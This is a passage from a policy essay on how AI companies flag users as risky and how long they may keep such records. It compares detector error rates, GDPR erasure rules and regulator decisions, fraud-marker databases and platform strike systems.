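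False alarms often share a cause. A crime novelist, for example, could trigger the same filter every week. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) provides some evidence from 1.5 million user messages, which were searched for mistreatment of the assistant with a word list and a moderation model. Among the flagged messages, 37.4% were exact copies of earlier flagged ones, including popular templates for getting around a model's rules. When only the word list flagged a message, the flag was correct 39.5% of the time. When the moderation model's harassment categories also flagged it, the figure was 35.0%, so agreement between the two detectors added no confidence. When only the moderation model flagged it, the figure was 8.1%. These percentages may not carry over to detecting danger to people, since the study looked for abuse of a chatbot.

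Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, offer evidence closer to the safety case. They tested a language model that flagged possible suicide risk or self-harm in real conversations with Ash, an assistant designed for mental health support. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that contained either. The model flagged all six, but it also flagged five of the other 594 (a false-alarm rate of 0.8%), so only six of its 11 flags were right. At the same error rates, only about 11% of flags would be right if one conversation in 1,000 contained such content, instead of one in 100. Six cases are also too few to show that the model rarely misses one.

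Detectors miss some people. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the company's filters have let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these cases but also flag more harmless people.

How many false flags are acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. Showing a user a crisis-line number they don't need does little harm. The harm was much greater for a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. She made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans while chatting with classmates, Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother told Lurye that police strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight.

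### How false flags accumulate

The base-rate calculation counts flags from a single round of checks, but companies check conversations continuously. The longer they keep each flag, the more harmless users have one on file. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless users each month, independently of earlier months, and the company keeps each flag for n months, the share of harmless users with at least one flag on file is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

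At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a month, about 2.4% of harmless users would have a flag if flags lasted two years, and about 8.1% if they lasted seven. On a service with 100 million harmless users, that is about 2.4 million or 8.1 million people. Anthropic normally keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their scores for up to seven, but the 0.1% is an assumption, so these results don't estimate how many Claude users have a false flag. If the same people set off the detector repeatedly, fewer users would have flags, but some would have many.

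Human review could reduce these numbers considerably. If reviewers promptly removed 90% of false flags, the shares would fall to about 0.24% and 0.84%. The remaining flags would also be more likely to be right, but most could still be wrong. In the example of 1,000 dangerous users, if reviewers kept every true flag and removed 90% of the false ones, about 9% of the remaining flags would be right. If they removed 99% of the false ones, just under half would be right.

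Clinicians who reviewed Ash conversations removed many false flags. Stamatis and colleagues sent them conversations that the language model had flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had not. In September 2025, the language model had to flag a conversation in at least one of four runs, and the clinicians found no suicide risk or self-harm in 231 of 276 conversations. In December, it had to flag a conversation in at least three runs, and they found none in 33 of 68.

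Less thorough review may leave most of the errors in place. Gaggle's staff look at screenshots of flagged material before the company alerts a school, but school officials in Lawrence judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months to be non-issues. Over 200 of these false alarms came from homework. In Vancouver, about 10% of the district's students were the subject of an alert in one year, including some who were in real trouble. At the arts school attended by the girl with the short story, about one in four students were the subject of an alert.

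## What the right to erasure requires and allows

A person can ask a company to erase records they have never seen, but the company may be entitled to refuse. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a request succeeds only if at least one of six grounds applies and none of five exceptions does. None of the exceptions mentions safety, security or fraud. Regulators have still let companies keep data on people the companies had banned, because the companies showed that none of the six grounds applied.

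### Six grounds and five exceptions

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) places the duty to erase on the controller, which is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here that is the AI company. It has to erase data without undue delay if at least one of these grounds applies:

| Ground in Article 17(1) | When it might help Marta |
|---|---|
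| (a) The company no longer needs the data for the purposes it collected or used it for | A reviewer dismissed a flag, and nobody has any further use for it |
| (b) The person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis | The company relied on her consent to keep the record |
| (c) The person objects, and the company has no overriding reason to continue | She objects to a flag, and the company can't justify keeping it |
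| (d) The company processed the data unlawfully | It never had a valid legal basis for scoring her messages |
| (e) Another law requires erasure | A national law sets a maximum period, which has passed |
| (f) The company collected the data while offering an online service to a child, on the basis of consent | Probably never, though it might help her teenage son |

Article 17(3) allows a company to keep data to the extent necessary for any of five purposes: freedom of expression and information; a legal obligation or public task; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims.

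Some safety records fit these exceptions. If the law requires a company to preserve evidence of child sexual exploitation for the police, the offender can't have it erased. If Marta sues over a ban, the company can keep the records it needs to defend itself. But keeping every user's flags because one user might sue would stretch the exception for legal claims.

An ordinary chatbot company probably can't use the public health exception to keep notes on suicidal thoughts, because the exception refers back to narrower rules on health care and public health. The research exception might allow the company to keep flagged chats to improve a filter, but not to use them to decide how to treat Marta.

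### How a company can refuse without an exception

Suppose the company banned Marta for threatening her neighbour and kept her email address so that she couldn't use it to open a new account. She asks the company to erase the address.

The company collected the address to run her account, and that purpose ended with the ban, so ground (a) seems to apply. But Articles 5 and 6(4) allow a company to use data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one. Relevant factors include the link between the two purposes, the person's relationship with the company, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. Keeping banned users out is closely linked to running their accounts, so the company has a good argument that it still needs the address. Its argument would be much weaker if it wanted to sell the address to an insurer.

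The new purpose also needs a legal basis. For bans and fraud, companies usually rely on legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), which allows necessary processing without consent. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection's *Final decision pursuant to Article 60 under the General Data Protection Regulation*, a 2024 ruling on the online fashion shop Boozt, explains the three conditions a company has to meet:

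1. **Interest:** The company or someone else has a legitimate interest in the processing. The GDPR's preamble gives preventing fraud as an example.
2. **Necessity:** No less intrusive measure would reasonably protect that interest equally well.
3. **Balance:** The person's interests and rights don't override the company's. This depends on how serious the intrusion is, what people in that position could reasonably expect, and what the company has done to reduce the risks.

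Even if the company meets all three, Marta can object under Article 21 for reasons specific to her situation. The company must then stop processing her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. She might explain that her son typed the threats, or that she is blind and depends on the assistant to read her post. A general wish to start over probably wouldn't be enough.

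Finally, the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e) forbids a company from keeping personal data longer than it needs to. Once the company no longer needs Marta's address, ground (a) applies and she is entitled to have it erased.

The grounds overlap. If the company can't meet the three conditions and has no other legal basis, it is processing the address unlawfully, so ground (d) applies too. Whichever ground Marta chooses, the outcome will mostly depend on the same weighing of interests. In effect, EU law already has a conditional exemption for safety records, since the company can keep the record despite her request, but only while it can justify doing so in her case.

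### Four decisions about blocked users

When a case crosses borders within the EU, the regulator in the country where the company has its main base usually leads and consults the others. Four such cases concerned people whom a company had blocked.

In May 2019, a man whom Twitter had permanently suspended asked it to remove his email address and phone number and then delete his account. Twitter had found that his tweets broke its hateful conduct policy three times in less than two weeks. It eventually deleted his other account data but kept the address and number indefinitely. He could tell because Twitter immediately banned any new account he tried to create with them.

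Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2022) accepted Twitter's reason for keeping the two details, which was to stop him from using them to come back. It found that Twitter's interest in protecting its users outweighed his interests, and that Twitter had kept no more data than it needed for this purpose.

Other regulators worried about the lack of a time limit. Finland's regulator warned that accepting indefinite storage could create a new industry standard, and Italy's doubted that the practice was lawful. Twitter argued that it couldn't enforce a lifetime ban without keeping the details for life. The Irish regulator disagreed and wrote, "Indefinite retention of personal data is not an option for data controllers". It told Twitter to choose a specific period.

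The Data Protection Commission didn't say how long would be too long to keep the contact details, and left Twitter to decide based on its business needs and legitimate interests. It reprimanded Twitter for demanding photo ID from the man and for handling his request too slowly, but its formal order concerned only the photo ID. Twitter complied on time, according to the commission's *Case Studies Erasure*. If Twitter had chosen to keep the contact details for 20 years, it would have been hard to tell from this ruling whether that was lawful.

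In 2021, a user complained to Finland's regulator that a social app had deleted his account but still had a record that he had used the app. The company was based in Berlin, so Berlin's regulator investigated. When the company bans someone permanently, it keeps a file on them for 18 months. The file includes the reason for the ban, whether the user has been banned before, and a hashed device identifier, which is a code computed from the phone's own identifier that lets the company recognise the phone later.

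The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman's *Decision on the data subject's right to erasure* (2025) rejected the complaint. The Ombudsman reasoned that using account data to keep banned users out was compatible with the data's original purpose, since someone who breaks an app's rules could expect this use. A banned user could still return with another phone, but having to get one is usually an effective barrier. The alternatives, such as keeping login or contact details, would have required more information about the user. The complainant also raised nothing about his personal situation that called for erasure under Article 21.

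The decision supports the hash more strongly than it supports the 18-month retention period. That period had expired before the ruling, so the Ombudsman mentioned it without assessing whether it was too long. The Ombudsman also didn't separately examine whether the company needed the rest of the file, such as the reason for the ban.

A company can hash an email address or phone number just as it can a device identifier, and still recognise a banned user who enters the same details. The Irish regulator didn't consider this in its findings on retention in the Twitter case.

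Boozt blocked a customer who, in its view, had returned too many orders over 12 months and complained unusually often about the quality of her purchases. In November 2019, she asked Boozt to erase her data. In December, Boozt gave her the impression that it had deleted everything, but it still had her contact details, her order and return history, and a mark showing that she was blocked. It planned to keep the data for three years after the last order it had refused.

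The Swedish regulator accepted that Boozt could keep most of the data it had retained. The company had a legal duty to keep accounting records, which it said lasted seven years, and it could keep the data it needed to handle the customer's complaints and defend itself before consumer bodies. It also met two of the three conditions for keeping the data it used to enforce the block. Preventing misuse of its return terms was a legitimate interest, and it needed the data to maintain the block and reconsider it if she asked.

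The regulator weighed the interests and decided against Boozt, although several factors favoured the company. The data wasn't sensitive, and the customer could shop elsewhere. Few employees had access, someone had reviewed the block manually, and she could ask the company to reconsider. But Boozt had automatically analysed her buying behaviour over time, which the regulator considered intrusive, and it wasn't clear that the average customer would have expected this. The terms were hard to follow and seemed aimed at other kinds of misconduct.

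The regulator also thought Boozt hadn't properly examined milder measures, such as ending free returns for this customer. Boozt replied that someone who claims a product is faulty will send it back whether or not the return is free. This didn't persuade the regulator, which reprimanded the company and ordered it to stop using the customer's data for misuse and fraud prevention.

A user complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, about a company that had deactivated his account for suspected fraud and then refused to erase some of his data, including his account identifiers. The CNIL (2024) told him in a short letter that the Dutch regulator, which led the investigation, had found no breach.

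The letter cites Article 17(3) exceptions for the data the company kept for tax and legal claims, but only legitimate interest for the data it kept to prevent further fraud. This fits the route described above, but the letter gives no retention period and doesn't explain how the regulator weighed the interests, so it is weak support for keeping fraud records in general.

| Case | What the company kept | Reason for the block | Planned period | Result |
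|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Email address and phone number | Hateful conduct, on three occasions | Indefinite | Data accepted, indefinite period rejected |
| Social app | Hashed device identifier and a file on the ban | Breach of the terms of use | 18 months | Hash accepted, period not tested |
| Boozt | Contact details, order and return history, block | Returns and quality complaints | 3 years after the last refused order | Rejected |
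| Dutch case | Account identifiers and other data | Fraud | Not stated | Accepted |

### Why Boozt lost

The cases differ most clearly in what the users could expect. Twitter reminded the man of its policy after each violation, and he knew a ban was possible. Boozt's customer had agreed to terms that mentioned excessive returns, but ordinary shoppers who use free returns don't expect the shop to build a case against them.

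Boozt also kept much more data. An email address or a hashed identifier is enough to recognise someone who returns, whereas a full order history records their behaviour. Boozt had a reasonable motive for keeping it, since nobody can reconsider a block fairly without the evidence. Anthropic's scores, by contrast, can outlast the chats they are based on, so the evidence needed for a fair review may no longer exist.

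The kind of harm may have mattered too. Twitter was protecting other users from abuse, while Boozt was mainly protecting itself from costs. But the company that won the Dutch case may also have been protecting its own money.

These four cases can't establish a general rule. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, has more than 500 final decisions on erasure in its register, according to its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026). The Swedish regulator also stressed that it was ruling on one customer's data, not on policies like Boozt's in general.

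Still, the cases give some idea of how AI companies' records might fare. A company has the strongest case for keeping a record of a ban if it warned the user, keeps only an identifier with the reason and date, and deletes the record after a fixed period. An automated score looks more like Boozt's profile. Marta may not know it exists, she may have broken no rule, and the company may have built it from remarks she made over several months. Clear advance notice would improve the company's case. Anthropic's published retention periods help give that notice, although publishing a seven-year limit doesn't prove that seven years is necessary.

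Several AI companies publish no maximum retention period for some safety records. This can be lawful, because a company that can't state a period may instead tell users the criteria it uses to set one. OpenAI's list of factors, such as the sensitivity of the data, might meet this requirement. But a company that never deletes the records would be doing what the Irish regulator told Twitter it could not do.

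Under Article 12, a company that refuses an erasure request also has one month to tell the person why and that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. Twitter and Boozt both broke rules on informing people about their requests. Even if an AI company is entitled to keep a flag on Marta after she asks for erasure, it can't tell her that everything is gone.

### Records of self-harm and crime

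Notes about suicidal thoughts are much harder to keep against a user's wishes. They are very likely health data, which the GDPR defines to include information about mental health. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies, and the processing also needs an ordinary legal basis. Legitimate interest is not one of those exceptions, so the argument that worked for Twitter isn't enough.

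Suppose Marta tells an assistant one night that she wants to die, and the company makes a note so that the assistant will be careful in later chats. A week afterwards she asks for the note to be erased. The company could look to several parts of Article 9:

- **Explicit consent.** She may have agreed to such notes in advance, but she can withdraw her consent. Unless the company has another legal basis, it then has to erase the note under ground (b). Consent can support a safety feature that users choose, but not a record designed to survive their change of mind.
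- **Vital interests.** A company may process health data to protect someone's life if that person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. This might cover an emergency in which Marta is unconscious. It's hard to apply to someone who is well enough to write an erasure request.
- **Legal claims.** If her family sued the company after her death, it could keep the chats as evidence. That would protect the company in court, but it wouldn't justify using the note to guide her later conversations.
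- **Health care.** Professionals bound by secrecy can rely on this exception, which is one reason clinical records follow different rules. A general-purpose chatbot company normally can't.
- **Substantial public interest.** This is the most promising exception, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, with safeguards for the person. A company can't create that basis by writing a safety policy.

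In the EU, then, a company that wants to keep notes on self-harm after the user asks for erasure will probably need a law that allows it. Such a law might be worth having, since the notes could prevent a death. But legislators would have to decide that this benefit justified overriding the user's request, and the evidence in the previous section that models predict suicide poorly would count against a broad permission.

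A note about danger to others isn't necessarily health data. "Said she wanted to hit her neighbour" describes a threat, while "has paranoid beliefs about her neighbour" describes her mental health. A high score in a filter's self-harm category may also count as health data, even if the company has deleted the chat, so replacing text with numbers isn't enough to avoid Article 9.

Records of threats raise a different difficulty, because a threat can be a criminal offence. Under Article 10, a private company can process data on criminal convictions and offences only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it, with safeguards. The Swedish regulator pointed this out in the Boozt case. Nobody had shown that the customer's conduct was criminal, but if Boozt had been processing data on offences, it would have had to meet the conditions of Article 10 as well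 as have a legitimate interest.

This could affect the most serious enforcement records. "Banned for breaking the rule on violence" is probably legally safer for a company to store than "banned for making a death threat", even if both describe the same message. A regulator might still treat the two records alike, especially if the company also kept the message. The GDPR gives companies more room to keep records of spam than of a suicidal crisis or a serious crime, which is awkward for safety.

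### How organisations use the exceptions

In 2025, 32 European regulators investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. More than a dozen of the regulators found problems with how organisations applied the exceptions, according to the EDPB's report. Some organisations applied exceptions automatically, without looking at the individual request. Others cited legitimate interest without properly weighing it against the person's interests, or without recording how they had done so. Some couldn't say how many requests they had refused.

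Many of the refusals may still have been right, since the regulators that carried out enforcement actions found them justified overall. Organisations tended to refuse either very few requests or more than half, and the EDPB suggests that those that refuse regularly have a valid exception to rely on. An organisation can reach the correct result without the reasoning the law requires, but the person who made the request then has no good way to check that result.

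The rules are confusing enough that even the regulators' report seems to cite the wrong provision. It places the balancing of legitimate interests under Article 17(3)(c), the public health exception, but presumably means Article 17(1)(c), the ground for erasure when someone objects to the processing of their data.

The findings are limited evidence about AI companies in particular. More than half of the answers came from public bodies, and about 70% of the organisations received fewer than ten erasure requests a year. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations, but many of the surveys were voluntary, so organisations with the worst practices may not have replied. Even so, the report is a reason to be cautious about a broad new exception for "safety". If organisations apply the existing exceptions automatically, they might well do the same with one that is vaguer and more useful to them.

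The report also found that some organisations did too little to protect data after lawfully refusing to erase it. They could have stored it separately or restricted its use, for example. For an AI company, this would mean keeping any record it holds to enforce Marta's ban out of advertising, training and personalisation.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is revising the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They also want to clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, which makes data harder to link to a person. The clarification could affect hashed identifiers like the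 one in the Finnish case.

The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament disagreed widely. So in late October the amendments were still a proposal, and companies had to follow the existing Article 17.

### The UK, California and Canada

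The UK kept Article 17 after leaving the EU but has made some safety processing easier to justify. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. A company relying on one of these must show that the processing is necessary but doesn't have to weigh its interest against the person's. A company in Boozt's position would still face the balancing test that Boozt failed, because enforcing a shop's return policy isn't on the list.

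The change helps less with notes on self-harm, because health data still needs a separate justification under UK law. The Data Protection Act 2018 provides one for safeguarding children and adults at risk, subject to conditions. But it covers adults only if they can't protect themselves because of their need for care and support, and many people who mention suicidal thoughts to a chatbot wouldn't fit that description. An AI company in the EU would probably need a specific law of this kind.

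California comes closest to a written safety exemption. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business can refuse to delete data if it shows that it reasonably needs the data to help ensure "security and integrity" and that its use of the data is proportionate. The term covers resisting fraudulent or illegal actions and ensuring people's physical safety. A company in the EU has to rely on several articles of the GDPR rather than a single exception. California's right to deletion is also narrower than the EU's. It applies to data that a business has collected from the consumer, so it may not cover a score that the company produced itself.

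Canadian privacy laws contain no explicit right to deletion, but people can withdraw their consent, subject to legal and contractual limits, and organisations must not keep personal data for longer than necessary. In their *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta applied these rules to the versions of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

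OpenAI made exceptions to its 30-day deletion period for fraud prevention, legal reasons and similar purposes. The regulators didn't reject these exceptions, but they objected that they couldn't properly review OpenAI's practices because it was still working on a formal policy for keeping and deleting personal data. OpenAI has since adopted a policy and a schedule with set periods for different kinds of user data, and the federal commissioner considers this part of the complaint conditionally resolved.

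Canadian law also requires some records to be kept for the user's benefit. In Quebec and British Columbia, an organisation that uses personal data to make a decision about someone has to keep that data for at least a year. The regulators' principles for generative AI similarly say that data should be kept long enough for people to exercise their right of access, particularly after a decision about them. If an AI company banned Marta over a message, a rule like this could require it to keep the message for a year, giving her time to obtain it and challenge the ban.

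## How long fraud records follow a customer

Banks already keep records that their customers can't delete. Suppose a friend asks Marta to receive £900 in her bank account and pass it on, and the money turns out to come from a scam. Her bank can close the account and file a marker, a record linking her to fraud, in a database that hundreds of other firms search. The marker can last six years, and she may learn about it only when another bank turns her down.

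### What a firm needs before it files a marker

Cifas, a non-profit membership organisation, runs the UK's largest database of this kind. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a firm can benefit from other members' records only if it contributes its own cases. It must file everyone involved who meets a four-part standard of proof:

1. The firm has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
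2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of Cifas' defined case types.
4. The firm rejected, withdrew or ended a product because of the fraud, unless it had to provide the product or the person had already received its full benefit.

This is less than a criminal court would require. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3619227* explains that a marker needs neither proof of fraud nor a conviction. But the ombudsman, a free service that settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, does expect more than suspicion. *Locked out*, Lipson's 2023 investigation for the consumer group Which?, describes a case in which the ombudsman ordered a bank to remove a marker because the bank hadn't shown that the customer was complicit. Marta's marker would therefore depend on what she knew about the £900 as well as where it went.

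Cifas members filed more than 444,000 cases in 2025, the most ever in one year, according to Rowe's *Fraud figures*. Almost three-quarters involved identity fraud or account takeover, so the name on a case may well belong to a victim. Cifas tells members to record innocent people too, for their own protection, and to distinguish them clearly from suspects. The warning for a victim of impersonation reads "Do Not Reject – Validation Required". In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3140140*, a firm appeared to have misread one of these warnings.

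### Shorter periods for weaker evidence

Cifas sets different retention periods for different records and limits what members can do with some of them. The table also includes the impersonation warning, whose period comes from the ombudsman's decision.

| Record | How long it lasts | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud risk | Up to 6 years | Refusal of services, credit or a job |
| Person at risk of being tricked into a payment | Up to 6 years | Delayed payments and other safeguards |
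| Protective Registration, for people who want extra identity checks | 2 years | Slower applications |
| Intelligence report on possible misconduct | Up to 18 months, longer in exceptional circumstances | An investigation, but the report can't be the reason for a refusal |
| Warning about a victim of impersonation | 13 months | Extra identity checks |
| Details of a scammer's methods and contacts | 12 months | Action against the scam by partners such as Meta |

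National Hunter, another British fraud database, ties how long it keeps a record even more closely to what the lender found. According to the money advice site Debt Camel, the database keeps an application for six months if the lender had no concerns, three years if the lender found an inconsistency, and six years if the lender marked it for referral.

An erasure request is unlikely to shorten the six years. Like the companies in most of the European cases on blocked users, Cifas relies on legitimate interest. Its *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment* says it will be "very rare" for Cifas to lack compelling grounds to keep a record that the evidence supports. In practice, a customer has to show that the marker is wrong. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3667585*, a man accepted that his marker was correct but asked his bank, TSB, to remove it early because of his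 current circumstances. The ombudsman sided with the bank.

Six years is a long time for one bad decision to follow someone, and it's not clear that a marker still predicts much by the end. Cifas members report preventing £2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2025, but that total doesn't separate the benefit of five-year-old markers from that of markers filed the same week. If most repeat attempts come early, a shorter retention period would keep most of the protection.

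### How a customer challenges a marker

Lipson found that the firm doesn't have to tell a customer it has filed a marker, and the marker doesn't appear on an ordinary credit report. Marta would have to ask Cifas for a copy of her data. She would then complain to the firm, which can take up to eight weeks to reply. If it refuses, Cifas reviews the case and aims to finish within a month. After that she can usually go to the ombudsman.

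The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers* lists the evidence the ombudsman expects to support a firm's account, including fraud reports from other banks, recordings of calls with the customer and statements for the six months before the disputed payments. The ombudsman can order the firm to remove a marker but can't consider a complaint against Cifas itself.

The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2026 decision *DRN-6164429* shows how uncertain even a well-documented case can be. Mr A, an 18-year-old, opened a Zopa Bank account in July 2025 to sell tickets. The next day he received £140 and spent it at once. The sender disputed the payment, and Zopa closed the account and filed a marker without giving Mr A a chance to explain.

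The ombudsman's investigator first thought this was a dispute between a buyer and a seller, but he changed his mind when Zopa produced further fraud reports about Mr A's ticket sales. The ombudsman who made the final decision disagreed with the investigator and told Zopa to remove the marker. The sender had complained that she hadn't received a service, which matched Mr A's account of selling tickets, and Mr A had messages about the sale. His screenshots had no dates, but he might have been able to provide better evidence if Zopa had asked him at the time. The ombudsman awarded no compensation because Mr A hadn't given enough evidence of the marker's effect on him.

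Fraud markers can stay on file even after a customer successfully disputes them. In another case before the Financial Ombudsman Service, the credit agency Experian told a man it had removed his markers when it hadn't. He had two bank accounts closed and about 16 credit applications declined, most likely because of the markers.

Figures obtained by Lipson show that the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31% of such complaints. That is close to its 35% average for all financial complaints that year, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Banking complaints hit 10 year high*. Some of the successful complaints may have been about something other than the marker, such as the way the bank closed the account. Cifas upheld a smaller share in its own reviews, 20% of 88 complaints in 2015 and 13% of 109 in 2016, according to its *Consumer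 Affairs*.

Cifas correctly replied to Lipson that the ombudsman overturns very few cases compared with the 409,000 that members recorded in 2022. If the ombudsman upheld 31% of the 1,155 complaints, about 360 people won, or fewer than one for every 1,000 cases. But many of those cases concern impostors, who are unlikely to complain. Members added 70,000 markers for misuse of an account that year, and 360 is about one for every 200 of those. Even this ratio is weak evidence of how many markers are wrong, because people can't contest a marker they don't know about, and firms settle most disputes before they reach Cifas or the ombudsman.

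### The American rules

In the United States, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services collect banks' reports of misused accounts and supply them to other banks. Negative information generally stays on their consumer reports for five years, according to *How long does negative information stay on ChexSystems and/or EWS consumer reports?*, guidance from the OCC, a federal bank regulator.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer reporting agency can't include most adverse information that is more than seven years old in its reports. Bankruptcies can be reported for ten years, and criminal convictions indefinitely. These limits don't apply to reports for loans or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or for jobs paying at least $75,000 a year. They also restrict only what an agency reports, so it may still store older items.

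A bank that rejects Marta because of one of these reports must tell her and name the agency, and she can then get a free copy. British firms have no such duty to reveal a Cifas marker. If Marta disputes an item in her report, the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the agency to investigate for free within 30 days, or 45 if she sends relevant information during that time. The agency must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or incomplete or can't verify, so Marta should win if the bank has lost its evidence.

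If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, the customer can add a short statement, and the agency must include it or a fair summary whenever it reports the item. If she asks, the agency must also tell recent recipients of her report about a deletion. It can restore a deleted item only if the bank certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and must then notify her.

These rights do less to prevent bad records. The personal finance site WalletHub, citing the National Consumer Law Center, reports that banks have no standard definition of fraud for ChexSystems, and that an entry for "suspected fraud" doesn't show whether the customer was the culprit or the victim. Cifas sets a clearer standard for filing, but American law gives people a better chance of finding and correcting a mistake.

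### Reports the customer isn't allowed to know about

If Marta's bank suspects that the £900 was the proceeds of crime, UK law also requires it to send a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. Telling her about the report can be a criminal offence, known as tipping off, if it is likely to harm an investigation. American law likewise forbids a bank from telling the people involved in a transaction that it has reported them.

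The report is secret because a money launderer who knew about it could move the money, destroy documents or warn others. But Marta can't correct a report she doesn't know about, even if a two-minute conversation would clear it up.

Anti-money-laundering law also sets retention periods. British firms must keep identity checks and transaction records for five years after the customer relationship or a one-off transaction ends, and then delete the personal data unless a specific reason, such as court proceedings, allows them to keep it. EU rules also require five years, which member states have been able to extend by up to five more. American banks must keep a copy of each suspicious activity report, with the supporting documents, for five years after filing it. Marta can't use the GDPR to have the required records erased during the retention period, because the bank is legally obliged to keep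 them.

AI companies that hide risk flags from users can also argue that disclosure would warn a suspect. Banks, however, report to a public authority under a law that specifies who must report and what records they must keep. An AI company that keeps a secret flag under its own policy has decided for itself to hide the flag and how long to keep it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited how long a private company can keep information that a public register has already deleted. German courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The official insolvency website published such releases for six months. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, copied them and kept the copies for three years under an industry code of conduct.

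The Court held that SCHUFA couldn't keep the data longer than the public register did. The release from debt was meant to let people take part in economic life again, but lenders who saw a record of it would treat it as a bad sign. German legislators had decided that after six months the person's interests outweighed other people's interest in knowing. Keeping the data after that was unlawful, so the two people were entitled to have it erased. The industry code couldn't justify a longer period. The Court left the German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold its own copy during the six months. SCHUFA had already shortened its period to six months earlier that year.

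The Court rejected the argument that a record should stay available because it is still useful, which AI companies might otherwise want to make. Three years of insolvency data probably did help lenders predict who would repay, but that didn't justify keeping it. However, the Court could rely on a deadline that legislators had set for the same information. There is no public register of worrying conversations with a similar deadline, so if a company banned Marta for a threat, a judge would have to decide without one how long the company could keep the record.

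### What would work for AI records

Fixed expiry dates would be easy to apply to AI safety records, and the practice of keeping weaker evidence for less time is also worth copying. Anthropic does the opposite when it keeps a flagged chat's scores for years longer than its text. Cifas expects members to be able to produce the evidence for a case, and under the American dispute rules an agency would have to delete a score it could no longer verify. Neither rule governs Anthropic's internal records, but both support the sensible principle that a score used against someone shouldn't outlast the evidence for it. Deleting the score earlier would achieve this without keeping more of Marta's words.

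A standard of proof would also help, especially if companies treated an automated flag like one of Cifas' intelligence reports. The flag could prompt a reviewer to look at Marta's chats, but it couldn't by itself justify banning her. Mr A's case suggests asking the user for an explanation early, while they still have the evidence. The British system is a useful model for appeals because someone outside both the bank and Cifas can order the bank to remove a marker.

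The comparison is weaker on what the records describe. A fraud case usually involves a payment, an application or a document, and often a financial loss. Two people at the ombudsman's service could still disagree about Mr A's £140, even though they had a bank transfer, a complaint and messages about the tickets. Marta may have done nothing beyond typing the line about her neighbour's door, and there may be no loss. A reviewer could confirm that she wrote it and that it broke a rule, but better record-keeping wouldn't reveal whether she meant it. A standard that requires "clear, relevant and rigorous" evidence would work well for a ban after repeated threats, and would exclude most guesses about intent.

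Fraud is also much more common than planned violence. Lipson cites an Experian estimate that banks identify one in 100 current account applications as fraudulent. If one user in 100 were dangerous, instead of one in 100,000, about 91% of the flags from the violence detector in the earlier example would be right. A bank can therefore trust a flag much more than an AI company with an equally good detector can, though Experian's figure counts only what banks identify as fraud and may include mistakes.

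Cifas's records of people at risk are closer to an AI company's notes on self-harm. Protective Registration lasts two years, but the person who takes it out can ask to end it sooner. If a bank considers someone at risk of being tricked into a payment, however, Cifas may keep them on file for up to six years, and other banks may add safeguards to their accounts. Delaying a payment can save a person's savings with little inconvenience, but a note that someone once felt suicidal is far more sensitive, and legitimate interest alone can't justify keeping it. Protective Registration is the better model for those notes because the person can decide to end it.

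## How platforms remember bans and strikes

Social platforms usually remember a broken rule for less time than banks remember fraud. A strike, which is a violation that counts towards later penalties, lasts 90 days on YouTube and a year on Facebook and Instagram. A Cifas fraud marker can last six years. Bans often last much longer than strikes, and a platform can enforce a ban only if it keeps something that lets it recognise the person.

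### Strikes that expire

Suppose Marta posts a video threatening her upstairs neighbor. If this is her first violation, YouTube will typically remove the video and give her a warning. If she completes a short training session and doesn't break the same rule in the next 90 days, the warning expires. Her next violation brings a strike, and she can't upload anything for a week. A second strike within 90 days of the first bars her from posting for two weeks, and YouTube may remove her channel after a third. Each strike expires 90 days after YouTube issues it. For severe abuse, YouTube can close a channel without first giving a warning.

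Deleting a YouTube video doesn't remove the strike it received, and YouTube may issue a strike for content the user has already deleted. If deletion prevented or removed strikes, people could post abuse, wait until others had seen it, and then take it down to escape the penalty. The same reasoning supports keeping an AI company's enforcement record after the user deletes the chat that led to it. It isn't a reason to keep the chat too, except while the user can still appeal.

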